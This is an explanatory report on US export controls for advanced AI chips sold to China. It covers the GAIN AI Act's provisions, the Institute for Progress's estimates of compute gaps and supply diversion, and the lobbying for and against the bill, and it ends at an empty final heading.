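# Alec Stapp and the Institute for Progress on the GAIN AI Act and Congress's role in AI chip controls

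## Who decides which AI chips may be sold to China, and who are Alec Stapp and IFP?

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, and a few American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has limited their sale to China through export controls, rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government licence first. The president and the Commerce Department set nearly all of this policy. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to set part of it with the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

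Alec Stapp co-founded the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, including chips. When the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in February 2025, IFP recommended faster construction of data centres, support for American open-source AI, research into making AI reliable and secure, and better export control policy and enforcement. Its detailed work on chip sales comes from four researchers, Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist, who wrote both of its studies on selling Nvidia's chips to China. Stapp did not co-write either study, so the estimates and arguments in them are not his.

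### How the government controls a chip

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the president broad authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department exercises that authority through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides which goods need a licence for which destinations and grants or refuses the licences. Congress does not vote on these decisions.

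For AI chips the main yardstick is total processing performance. BIS takes the operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiplies them by the bit length of the numbers involved. If a chip works with several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is 1,600 for chips that pack their performance densely onto the silicon, as Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*

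Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the thresholds so that it could keep selling to China. But in April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. That summer the administration reversed itself and agreed to grant the licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that favours the controls, credited the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025). Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20.

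The next chip in question was the B30A, a proposed China version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. President Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by "30% to 50%", but he decided against it in November. On 8 December he approved the H200 in exchange for a 25% share of revenue, and a BIS rule set out the terms in January 2026. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* quotes him but defends the looser policy.

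Within eight months, the executive went from blocking the H20 to approving the H200, which has more than six times the processing speed, and Congress passed no law in either direction. The executive can also tighten controls alone. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) gives 16 November 2026 as the date of a BIS rule aimed at Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

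### IFP's estimates of the compute gap

Adamson and her co-authors published their Blackwell study in October 2025, while the B30A decision was still open. Nvidia had not released the chip, so they relied on press reports of its specifications. According to those reports, the B30A had half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, at about half the price. A Chinese lab could make up the difference by buying twice as many and linking them together. Including the extra networking, they estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

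They then estimated how much new AI computing power each country would gain in 2026, measured in "B300-equivalents". American designers would produce 6.89 million. For China, they averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50% for smaller Chinese firms, which gives 167,000. They assumed that American buyers would get 75% of the American-designed chips not sold to China, and partner countries would get the rest. If none are sold to China, the American share is about 5.2 million, or 31 times China's own production.

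The other scenarios vary how many American chips reach China and whether factories can expand to meet the extra demand. If factories can't expand, every chip made for China reduces the supply for other customers, because the China versions use the same scarce memory, wafers and packaging as the flagship chips.

| Policy in 2026 | American chips reaching China | US lead if supply expands | US lead if supply is fixed |
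|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31x | 31x |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of planned US output | 11.7x | 11.2x |
| Conservative sales | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0x | 3.3x |
| Baseline sales | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| Aggressive sales | 45% of all US designers' planned output | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x |

The percentages matter more than anything else in the model, and they are of uneven quality. The 26% is the share of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the 2022 controls, which is a reasonable starting point. The 45% is more speculative. It borrows from 2024, when Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The aggressive case also requires companies such as Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, to start selling them to China or to build large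 data centres there. (For the 1.6x case the study's text gives 31% of planned output, but the result only works with 45%; 31% is China's share once production has expanded.)

The ratios compare only one year's new chips. The gap in chips already installed is much smaller, and the same study puts the existing American advantage in AI supercomputing at about five to one.

Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for the H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, dated 7 December, the day before the approval. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, and a training cluster built from it costs about 50% more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. The researchers therefore assumed that the same Chinese budget would buy 70% as much compute as in the Blackwell case. They also capped Chinese subsidies at $15 billion and assumed that China would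 keep smuggling some Blackwells, since those would remain banned.

The results depend on whether AI labs train with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while Hopper chips go no lower than 8 bits. In late 2025 the leading labs were not yet using 4-bit calculation at scale for training. If they stay with 8 bits, the American lead in 2026 chips is 21x with no exports or smuggling, and between 4.0x and 1.3x with unlimited H200 sales. If they switch to 4 bits, the lead is 49x without exports and between 6.7x and 2.1x with them. The study is inconsistent about these figures. Its summary gives 1.2x as the lowest, and one sentence attaches the 4.0x to 1.3x range to labs that do use 4-bit calculation, which can't be right, because 4-bit calculation helps the side with Blackwell chips.

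Nvidia's marketing rated Blackwell systems 30 times better than the H200 at inference (running a finished model), a figure likely to be cited by anyone who considers the H200 obsolete. Khan and colleagues traced most of that gap to how the comparison was made. A factor of 2 came from comparing 4-bit with 8-bit calculation, 3.5 from linking 72 Blackwells tightly together while limiting the H200 to groups of eight, and 2.5 from ignoring the H200's lower price. Removing all three reduces the advantage to about 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the weakest, since it relies on a way of linking Hopper chips that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Without that linking, industry experts told IFP, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective on typical large models.

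Events since then have made the no-smuggling baseline less plausible. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts with H200s and 15.1 with B300s, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s or 800,000 B300s. In IFP's unit, that is very roughly 300,000 to 800,000, compared with the 276,000 that its smuggling scenarios assume for 2026. The comparison is inexact because the SemiAnalysis total may cover several years. Still, the 31x figure assumes a ban without smuggling, which nobody has managed to enforce, so the 11x row is the fairer one to compare with legal sales.

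### Do sales slow China's chip industry or speed it up?

The main reply to IFP concerns what happens after 2026. On this view, a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which then gains revenue, customers and outside engineers who help fix its software. The controls therefore give the United States a few years' lead but create a permanent competitor. Daniel Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI ecosystems. In November, he warned in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026) that sweeping new limits could weaken American chip companies to the benefit of Chinese ones, and he favored targeted enforcement instead.

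In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) makes a milder version of this argument, accepting that controls can delay China but doubting that they can secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home. The Brookings article argues instead that a few years' delay is worth little if superintelligence is far off. It relied on now-outdated evidence that AI progress had plateaued.

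IFP's researchers answer that Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales don't reduce Huawei's and only add to China's total supply. Adamson and colleagues put Huawei's output at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. They attribute the shortage to separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Estimates of the usable share of Huawei's AI chips range from 5% to 20%, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is even scarcer. China's expected production for 2026 would supply only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. That is a third of the Chinese output assumed in IFP's scenarios, so those scenarios overstate China's output unless Huawei still has foreign memory in storage.

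Other estimates are similar, although not all are independent. David Feith's June 2026 congressional testimony, published as *AI American Dream*, gives the same 1% to 2%, but he takes it from IFP. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes its own calculation, assuming that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei would still supply only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

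IFP's second answer is that Beijing wants a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does, and can reserve customers for Huawei by decree. China's conduct fits this fairly well. Chinese regulators moved against the H20 after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. After the H200 was approved, Chinese officials told AI labs to run their models on domestic chips while they considered allowing the H200 for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Beijing is therefore unlikely to let American imports take the customers its own chipmakers need. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) that by November 2026 some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold China's industry back.

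None of this refutes Castro, because he is talking about the pace of China's effort, and we can only guess what China would have built without the controls. IFP's case is strong for 2026 and 2027, when factory capacity limits what Huawei can sell. It is weaker after that, and Khan and colleagues make it conditional on the United States and its allies keeping and strengthening the equipment controls. They cite a forecast that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, would raise production of Huawei's AI processors about 2.75 times during 2026. They also concede that a complete ban might push the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to improve Huawei's software, though they think this is already happening and matters little while the chips are scarce.

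In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* of December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds extend the comparison to 2030. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, a broader measure than IFP's single year of production, and find smaller gaps. If Washington strikes deals with Beijing and steers Chinese demand for rented chips to American cloud companies, the US lead peaks at 7x in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5x, or to 3x if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production. If Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access (renting chips in a data centre abroad) and withdraws the H200 licences, the lead in 2027 doubles from 6x to 12x. By 2030 it reaches 17x if Chinese production grows slowly, or drops to 5x if production grows fast.

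Rhodium Group varies China's production separately within each policy, so its model can't show whether strict controls cause faster growth. But even if the critics are entirely right that strict controls produce the fast Chinese build-up and sales produce the slow one, the American compute lead in 2030 is 5x under either policy, and strict controls give a larger lead in the years before. The critics' case for sales therefore has to rest on something other than compute, such as the revenue American chip companies would earn in China, or the leverage Washington might gain if Chinese AI went on depending on American hardware.

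## What would the GAIN AI Act have required, and would it have left more chips for American buyers?

The GAIN AI Act would have let a company sell advanced chips to a Chinese buyer only after offering them to American buyers, so officials would not have had to decide how large a compute lead the United States needs. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the measure on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The Senate passed the defence bill with a version of the amendment on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Stand-alone bills followed in both chambers, but negotiators left the measure out of the final NDAA.

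Warren said the bill would stop American customers, including start-ups, from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that American researchers can't use. The bill's sponsors and allies made these arguments, not Stapp. IFP's supply study, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), examines the factual claim behind them. It describes the bill as part of a bipartisan "America First" effort on compute but does not endorse it.

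### Which chips the bill covered

The September filing, in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered any chip that met one of three tests:

- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6 (density is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres);
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2;
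- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, a connection to other chips of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

The November bills added a fourth test, a processing score of 4,800 at any density. They also excluded chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

The H200's score of about 15,800 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H20 is usually listed at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 (296 × 8), just 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. But its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bandwidth threshold. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) concluded that the bill would cover the H20 because of its bandwidth. Bandwidth matters because a model that generates text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so slow memory leaves a fast processor idle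 much of the time.

Neither the Banks-Warren filing nor the November bills would have banned exports of all chips scoring 4,800 or more, although Tom's Hardware reported that the bill would. The filing uses that score only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, which urged the Commerce Department to refuse export licences for such chips. In the November bills, the score only makes a chip subject to the certification procedure. Under any of these texts, a seller could still have exported an H200 to China if it met the conditions and BIS agreed.

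### Which foreign buyers came second

The versions differ most on this point. The September filing required a licence for exports to every country outside certain groups of allies and partners, but sellers had to put Americans first only when exporting to some of them. These were countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and "countries of concern", meaning those that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* names China, Russia and Venezuela as examples of embargoed countries.

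According to Tom's Hardware, the Senate leadership's draft, released the same day, was wider and put American buyers ahead of those in Europe and Britain too. Chris MacKenzie's statement for Carson's group, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, also referred to sales "abroad". But two days later Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, offered an amendment that gave Americans priority over buyers in China and other "countries of concern", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

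MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, used the same narrower phrase for the text that passed in October. That text also had an unusual condition, described in *"America First" for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The seller had to certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. It is hard to see how Nvidia could have known this about a customer such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries.

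The stand-alone bills dropped that condition and covered buyers according to their ownership as well as their location. U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the House bill introduced on 31 October, applied to any entity located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent was there. It defined these countries as those on two existing lists in the export regulations, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Six senators, led by Banks and Warren, used the same definition in their 6 November bill, also called the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*.

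If a Chinese company bought chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the September filing would have required certification only if Malaysia itself counted as a country of concern. The November bills would have required it either way. Neither version would have covered a Chinese company that rents chips from a Malaysian owner, because renting doesn't transfer the chips.

The November bills would also have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to their own data centres in other countries without the usual licence. These companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, pass annual checks and limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10%.

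### A Chinese order, step by step

Suppose a Chinese cloud company agrees to buy 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, roughly what Chinese buyers were reportedly paying in early 2026. Under the Senate's November bill, Nvidia would have had to publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips, but it would not have had to disclose the customer, price or delivery schedule. The September filing would have required sellers to publish the price and quantity, and BIS to set up a portal where Americans could see the offers and combine small requests to match a large order.

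If an American start-up then asked for 2,000 of the chips, Nvidia would have had to put it ahead of the Chinese company, as long as the start-up took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. BIS would have had to issue regulations defining those steps and setting the conditions under which Nvidia could go ahead with the Chinese sale if the start-up dropped out. If several American buyers wanted the same chips, Nvidia would have chosen among them, because both November bills barred officials from doing so. The House procedure was almost the same, but its first period was 15 calendar days and the American buyer had to accept the terms on offer.

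The other 8,000 chips could not go to China yet. Nvidia would also have had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American requests for the H200 or a comparable chip;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create a backlog, or reduce production for Americans, over the next 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

If American customers were paying $30,000 and Chinese customers were paying less, Nvidia would have had to lower the American price or raise the Chinese one. BIS would have had to refuse any licence application that lacked the certification. It could also have refused applications that included the certification, since the bill didn't require it to grant any licence.

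The backlog condition looks much stricter than the right of first refusal. In the Senate's November bill, a chip counts as comparable if it relies on a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply. An American company waiting for Blackwells might therefore have blocked a sale of H200s that no American wanted. The Institute for Progress cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025, and on this reading the bill would have worked as a ban until the backlog cleared. But an unfilled order counts only if the seller can't deliver within "commercially standard" lead times. If a year's wait is standard, there may be no backlog. The bill's practical effect would have depended mostly on which reading BIS chose.

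### Does a chip sold to China cost an American buyer one?

In September 2025, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything", and it separately denied that H20 sales affected its supply of other products. Chief executive Jensen Huang had seemed to contradict this when he said on a recent earnings call that "everything is sold out", but Nvidia said he meant cloud rentals, not chips. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in Transformer, thought the distinction was fair because cloud companies can run out of chips to rent while Nvidia can still supply new ones. He added that a wait of some months may be normal for such complicated products.

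Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) disagreed. He told Transformer that since 2022 buyers had wanted more chips than TSMC could manufacture for Nvidia, so sales to China would have come at other customers' expense. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund added that the H20 and Blackwell chips are made with the same components in the same factories.

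IFP's March 2026 study is more useful than either side's general statements because it separates chips already in stock from chips Nvidia has yet to make. Its findings on existing stock mostly support Nvidia. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and combined sales of the H200 and the older H100 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. IFP therefore found only weak public evidence that exporting existing H200s at current prices would take them from Americans.

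It did not rule this out, since the price of renting an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, which is unusual for an ageing chip. Some Americans might also have bought H200s at the Chinese price of $27,000, since online prices ran from $30,000 to $34,000. But large buyers can reportedly get them for as little as $17,000, and only Nvidia's private order books would show whether anyone was waiting for a discount.

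For new production, by contrast, the study counts capacity as diverted only if Chinese and American orders need the same input, that input is scarce, and Americans would otherwise have got the chips made with it. The inputs are processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins the two. All three were scarce in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for the company's 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity, the memory maker Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand, and TSMC's packaging lines were full until at least the middle of the year.

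The overlap is closest in memory. The H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, use identical memory stacks, so Nvidia can move stacks from one to the other on its own. The H200 overlaps less with Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, which needs newer memory and a finer manufacturing process. But TSMC's production lines for the two generations share 85% to 90% of their tools. A short run of H200s would hardly affect Rubin production, but sustained production could delay the conversion of older lines.

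An H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each new H200 therefore gives China 1,979 trillion operations per second but uses memory that could have supported 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion on B200s, or 1.7 times as much.

IFP presents such figures as maximums, and the real American loss is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that memory makers can't expand, that memory is the scarcest input, and that every lost B200 would have gone to an American buyer. The study estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and applying that share lowers the ratio to about 1.3. If wafers are scarcer than memory, the ratio falls further, because a B200 needs two large processor dies and an H200 needs only one. With both adjustments,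 the United States still loses with every new H200, but slightly less than China gains.

Nvidia's conduct supports the study on this point. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved the capacity to Vera Rubins for American customers. Weeks later, Huang said that H200 production was restarting. This makes it hard to believe, for 2026, the broader claim that sales abroad never leave fewer chips for American buyers. It doesn't prove that Nvidia's 2025 statements about the H20 were false, since they concerned a different chip and year.

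Which American companies lose out depends on where Nvidia gets the capacity to make the chips it exports. If it uses capacity it already has, its other customers wait, and companies such as xAI that buy almost only from Nvidia are hurt most. If it books extra capacity at TSMC, there might be less left for Google's or Amazon's chips, or for Apple's, in which case the United States would get fewer iPhones but lose no AI compute.

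Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) raises another doubt, that electricity rather than chips is holding American companies back. It quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of "the space or the power", not processors. Amazon's Andrew Jassy also pointed to power, though he expected that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. IFP's study counts delayed chip orders but does not check whether the buyers had the space and power to use the chips. First claim on a B200 does little for a company until it has a powered building to put it in. Other companies evidently did have room, since Nvidia found customers for the capacity it freed in March.

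### What the January 2026 rule already required

The terms BIS set for H200 sales in January 2026 included a version of the bill's central idea. A company applying for a licence must certify that its exports will not delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports will not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for use in the United States, and it must support both certifications with data.

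Shipments of a chip to China also may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance. The Institute for Progress used sales estimates from the research group Epoch AI to calculate that this limit would permit the export of about 790,000 H200s. It assumed that H200s made up roughly half of the 4.3 million Hopper chips sold and that three-quarters of them stayed in the United States.

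In some ways the supply clauses go further than the GAIN AI Act. They also protect buyers of phone and gaming chips, and the capacity clause covers chips TSMC might have made for Nvidia's competitors. But they give Americans no public notice of a planned sale and no right to claim the chips. They cover only chips for use in the United States and don't forbid selling to China at a lower price. The administration can also revise the rule at any time.

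The rule also gives no method for deciding whether an export diverts supply. IFP's study offers one and lists questions for BIS to ask TSMC and the memory makers as well as applicants, because Nvidia can't know what TSMC would do with a freed production line. If the study is right about early 2026, no company could honestly have made the second certification for newly produced H200s, and the rule, applied literally, would allow China almost nothing beyond chips already in stock.

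### Prices and lost markets

Brookings argues that a right of first refusal lowers prices, because foreign buyers know that an American can take any deal they negotiate, and that public notices would give rival chipmakers useful information. The second point fits the September filing, which would have made sellers publish their prices. It is much weaker against the Senate's November bill, which exempts sellers from disclosing prices, contract terms or customers. That bill was almost four weeks old when the article appeared. Chinese buyers would still have been unsure of keeping their deals, but a seller loses little from that in a shortage, when someone else will buy the same chips.

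Brookings makes a stronger case that the bill's language is vague. A company would have had to predict a year of supply in an industry where one late factory can create a backlog, and officials could have judged that prediction afterwards. They could have held the seller only to what it could "reasonably foresee" from information it had. That standard would have helped the seller in court, but a sales manager still wouldn't have known whether to sign a contract.

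Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, opposes the bill on commercial grounds in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He calls it protectionism and says the shortage it targets doesn't exist, quoting a White House official who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. He argues that the paperwork would slow deliveries and that lost foreign revenue would hold back research. He also describes the chips in question as not otherwise restricted for Chinese users, but this was wrong about the H20, which had required a BIS licence since April 2025.

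Howell's two main complaints also weaken each other. If American buyers have all the chips they want, nobody exercises the right of first refusal, and the Chinese sale goes ahead after a few weeks' delay. If they don't, Nvidia can sell them the chips it can't send to China, and it loses little revenue. Nvidia could still be worse off in China once the shortage ends, because customers who have moved their software to Huawei's chips may not come back. That concern carries less weight if Beijing wouldn't have let Nvidia keep those customers anyway, and its treatment of the H20 suggests that it wouldn't have.

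## How did Nvidia lobby against the chip bills, and who lobbied for them?

Nvidia publicly attacked the GAIN AI Act on 4 September 2025, two days after Senators Banks and Warren filed it. Two trade associations wrote to Congress opposing it within the week, and the White House also came out against it before the end of the month. The Senate kept the measure anyway, but it failed in negotiations with the House over the final defence bill.

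### Into the defence bill and out again

The technology trade group ITI (2025) noted in its letter of 8 September that the measure entered the Senate's NDAA in a manager's package, a bundle of amendments that the bill's managers put forward together. Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the measure's supporters had bypassed the usual committee review. He had a point, and the shortcut also hurt the supporters, because the Senate's 77 to 20 vote in October was on the whole defence bill and doesn't show how many senators would have fought for the measure.

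By then David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted to flood world markets with American chips and had recently made deals over sales to China, and it thought the bill would interfere with both. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described a broader effort in which White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure.

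Huang discussed export controls with Trump in Washington on 3 December and also met members of Congress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, which relied on a Reuters source for the conversation with Trump. Outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office, Huang told reporters he was there to "answer questions about AI". That week, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, called this a massive lobbying win for the company. On 8 December, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China.

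The White House probably mattered more than Huang's visit. Its officials had been working against the measure for more than two months, and two weeks before he arrived, Bloomberg Government thought the bill's prospects were dimming. Nvidia's lobbying disclosures don't show which mattered more, because companies report a single quarterly total for federal lobbying costs without dividing it by bill.

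### Nvidia's case and how the bill changed

Besides denying that its foreign sales left American customers short, Nvidia argued that they enlarged the market for other American businesses. Neuffer's letter made the most detailed case on the industry's behalf. He argued that:

- any American could halt an export indefinitely just by signalling interest in the chips;
- the normal time it takes to make a chip to order might count as a "backlog";
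- sellers would have to publish prices and other confidential business information, which raised antitrust problems;
- companies could no longer make routine transfers of chips between their own offices;
- the licence requirement would spread to gaming chips and to more than 140 additional countries.

He wrote that foreign customers would then see American suppliers as unreliable and buy elsewhere, leaving the industry with less money for research and factories. ITI added that the extra licensing work would strain BIS's already limited resources.

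Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Brad Carson's group, told senators that the bill put no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. ARI's letter and Neuffer's, which gave the figure of 140 countries, described different parts of the bill. Neuffer was right that the licence requirement would cover many countries, and ARI was right that most foreign buyers would not have had to let American buyers go first.

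The sponsors dealt with much of this in their November bills, which dropped gaming chips, eased transfers to companies' own data centres, set deadlines for American buyers and, in the Senate version, let sellers keep their prices private. The bills kept the backlog certification, potentially the strictest condition.

The changes did not persuade the White House or Nvidia. After his December meetings, Huang said he supported export controls but called this bill "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI diffusion rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, would have limited chip exports to most countries. The comparison has some basis in the September filing, which required licences for exports to most of the world, but it is hard to defend for the November bills, which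 were aimed at China and other countries of concern. Nvidia kept fighting after the sponsors had removed many of the burdens on its other business, so its main objection was probably to losing sales in China.

### The "doomer" campaign and IFP's funders

Nvidia also attacked the bill's supporters. In its 4 September statement to Tom's Hardware, it applied the phrase "doomer science fiction" to the diffusion rule and accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn Trump's AI policy. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia and its allies linked the bill to such people and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes some people who work on the dangers of AI.

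Sacks accused Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, of paying for a global campaign warning of "Godlike" AI, and he called its grants "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025). As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll can't establish that the foundation caused this difference. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on both AI's risks and its benefits.

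The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists Open Philanthropy among its funders, along with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says it accepts nothing from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy's grants database entry, *Institute for Progress*, lists $2,215,000 awarded in 2021 and $9,341,660 in 2023, about $11.6 million in all. IFP's early donors also included Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, and the Future Fund, which gave $480,000, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* (2022).

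Open Philanthropy filed both sets of grants under innovation policy, not AI risk, and said the first supported work on subjects such as immigration and scientific research. The charge still covers IFP's chip research, because the 2023 grants were for general support and IFP can spend most of its income as it likes. IFP also chooses issues by asking whether they are important, tractable and neglected, as effective altruists do. IFP is therefore connected to effective altruism through its funding and, to some extent, its outlook.

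But the connection is weak evidence about whether IFP is right. IFP's studies of chip sales depend on factory capacity, prices and the number of chips China can make, and a reader can check those figures without sharing anyone's fears about AI. The known replies to the "doomer" charge came from Open Philanthropy and the bill's Republican backers, not from Stapp.

The campaign also targeted Banks's office. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the office had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit linked to effective altruism, before it drafted the bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's and Warren's staff drafted letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. One person close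 to the institute said that its fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. The fellow may have influenced the bill, but the timing alone doesn't show it. Banks presented the bill as an "America First" measure and promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast.

### Who supported the GAIN AI Act

Carson signed the supporters' letter of 9 September for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The only other signatory was Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic policy think tank. They wrote that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that some analysts expected advanced packaging to remain a bottleneck until 2028. They added that if Nvidia really had chips to spare, it had little to fear from the bill.

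A second letter followed in late October, the week Trump discussed chip sales with China's president, Xi Jinping. In *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, MacKenzie names six signers, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and two former National Security Council officials, David Feith and Chris McGuire. None of the six works for IFP. They had long-standing worries about China, so "doomer" is a poor description of the coalition as a whole.

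Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, also supported the bill, according to Bloomberg. It would have given them priority over Chinese cloud companies for scarce chips. Both run data centres around the world, and under the November versions they might have qualified to supply those centres without the usual licences. Their support weakens the claim that the bill was simply bad for American technology companies, though they had a commercial interest in supporting it, just as Nvidia had in opposing it.

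### The push for new bills in 2026

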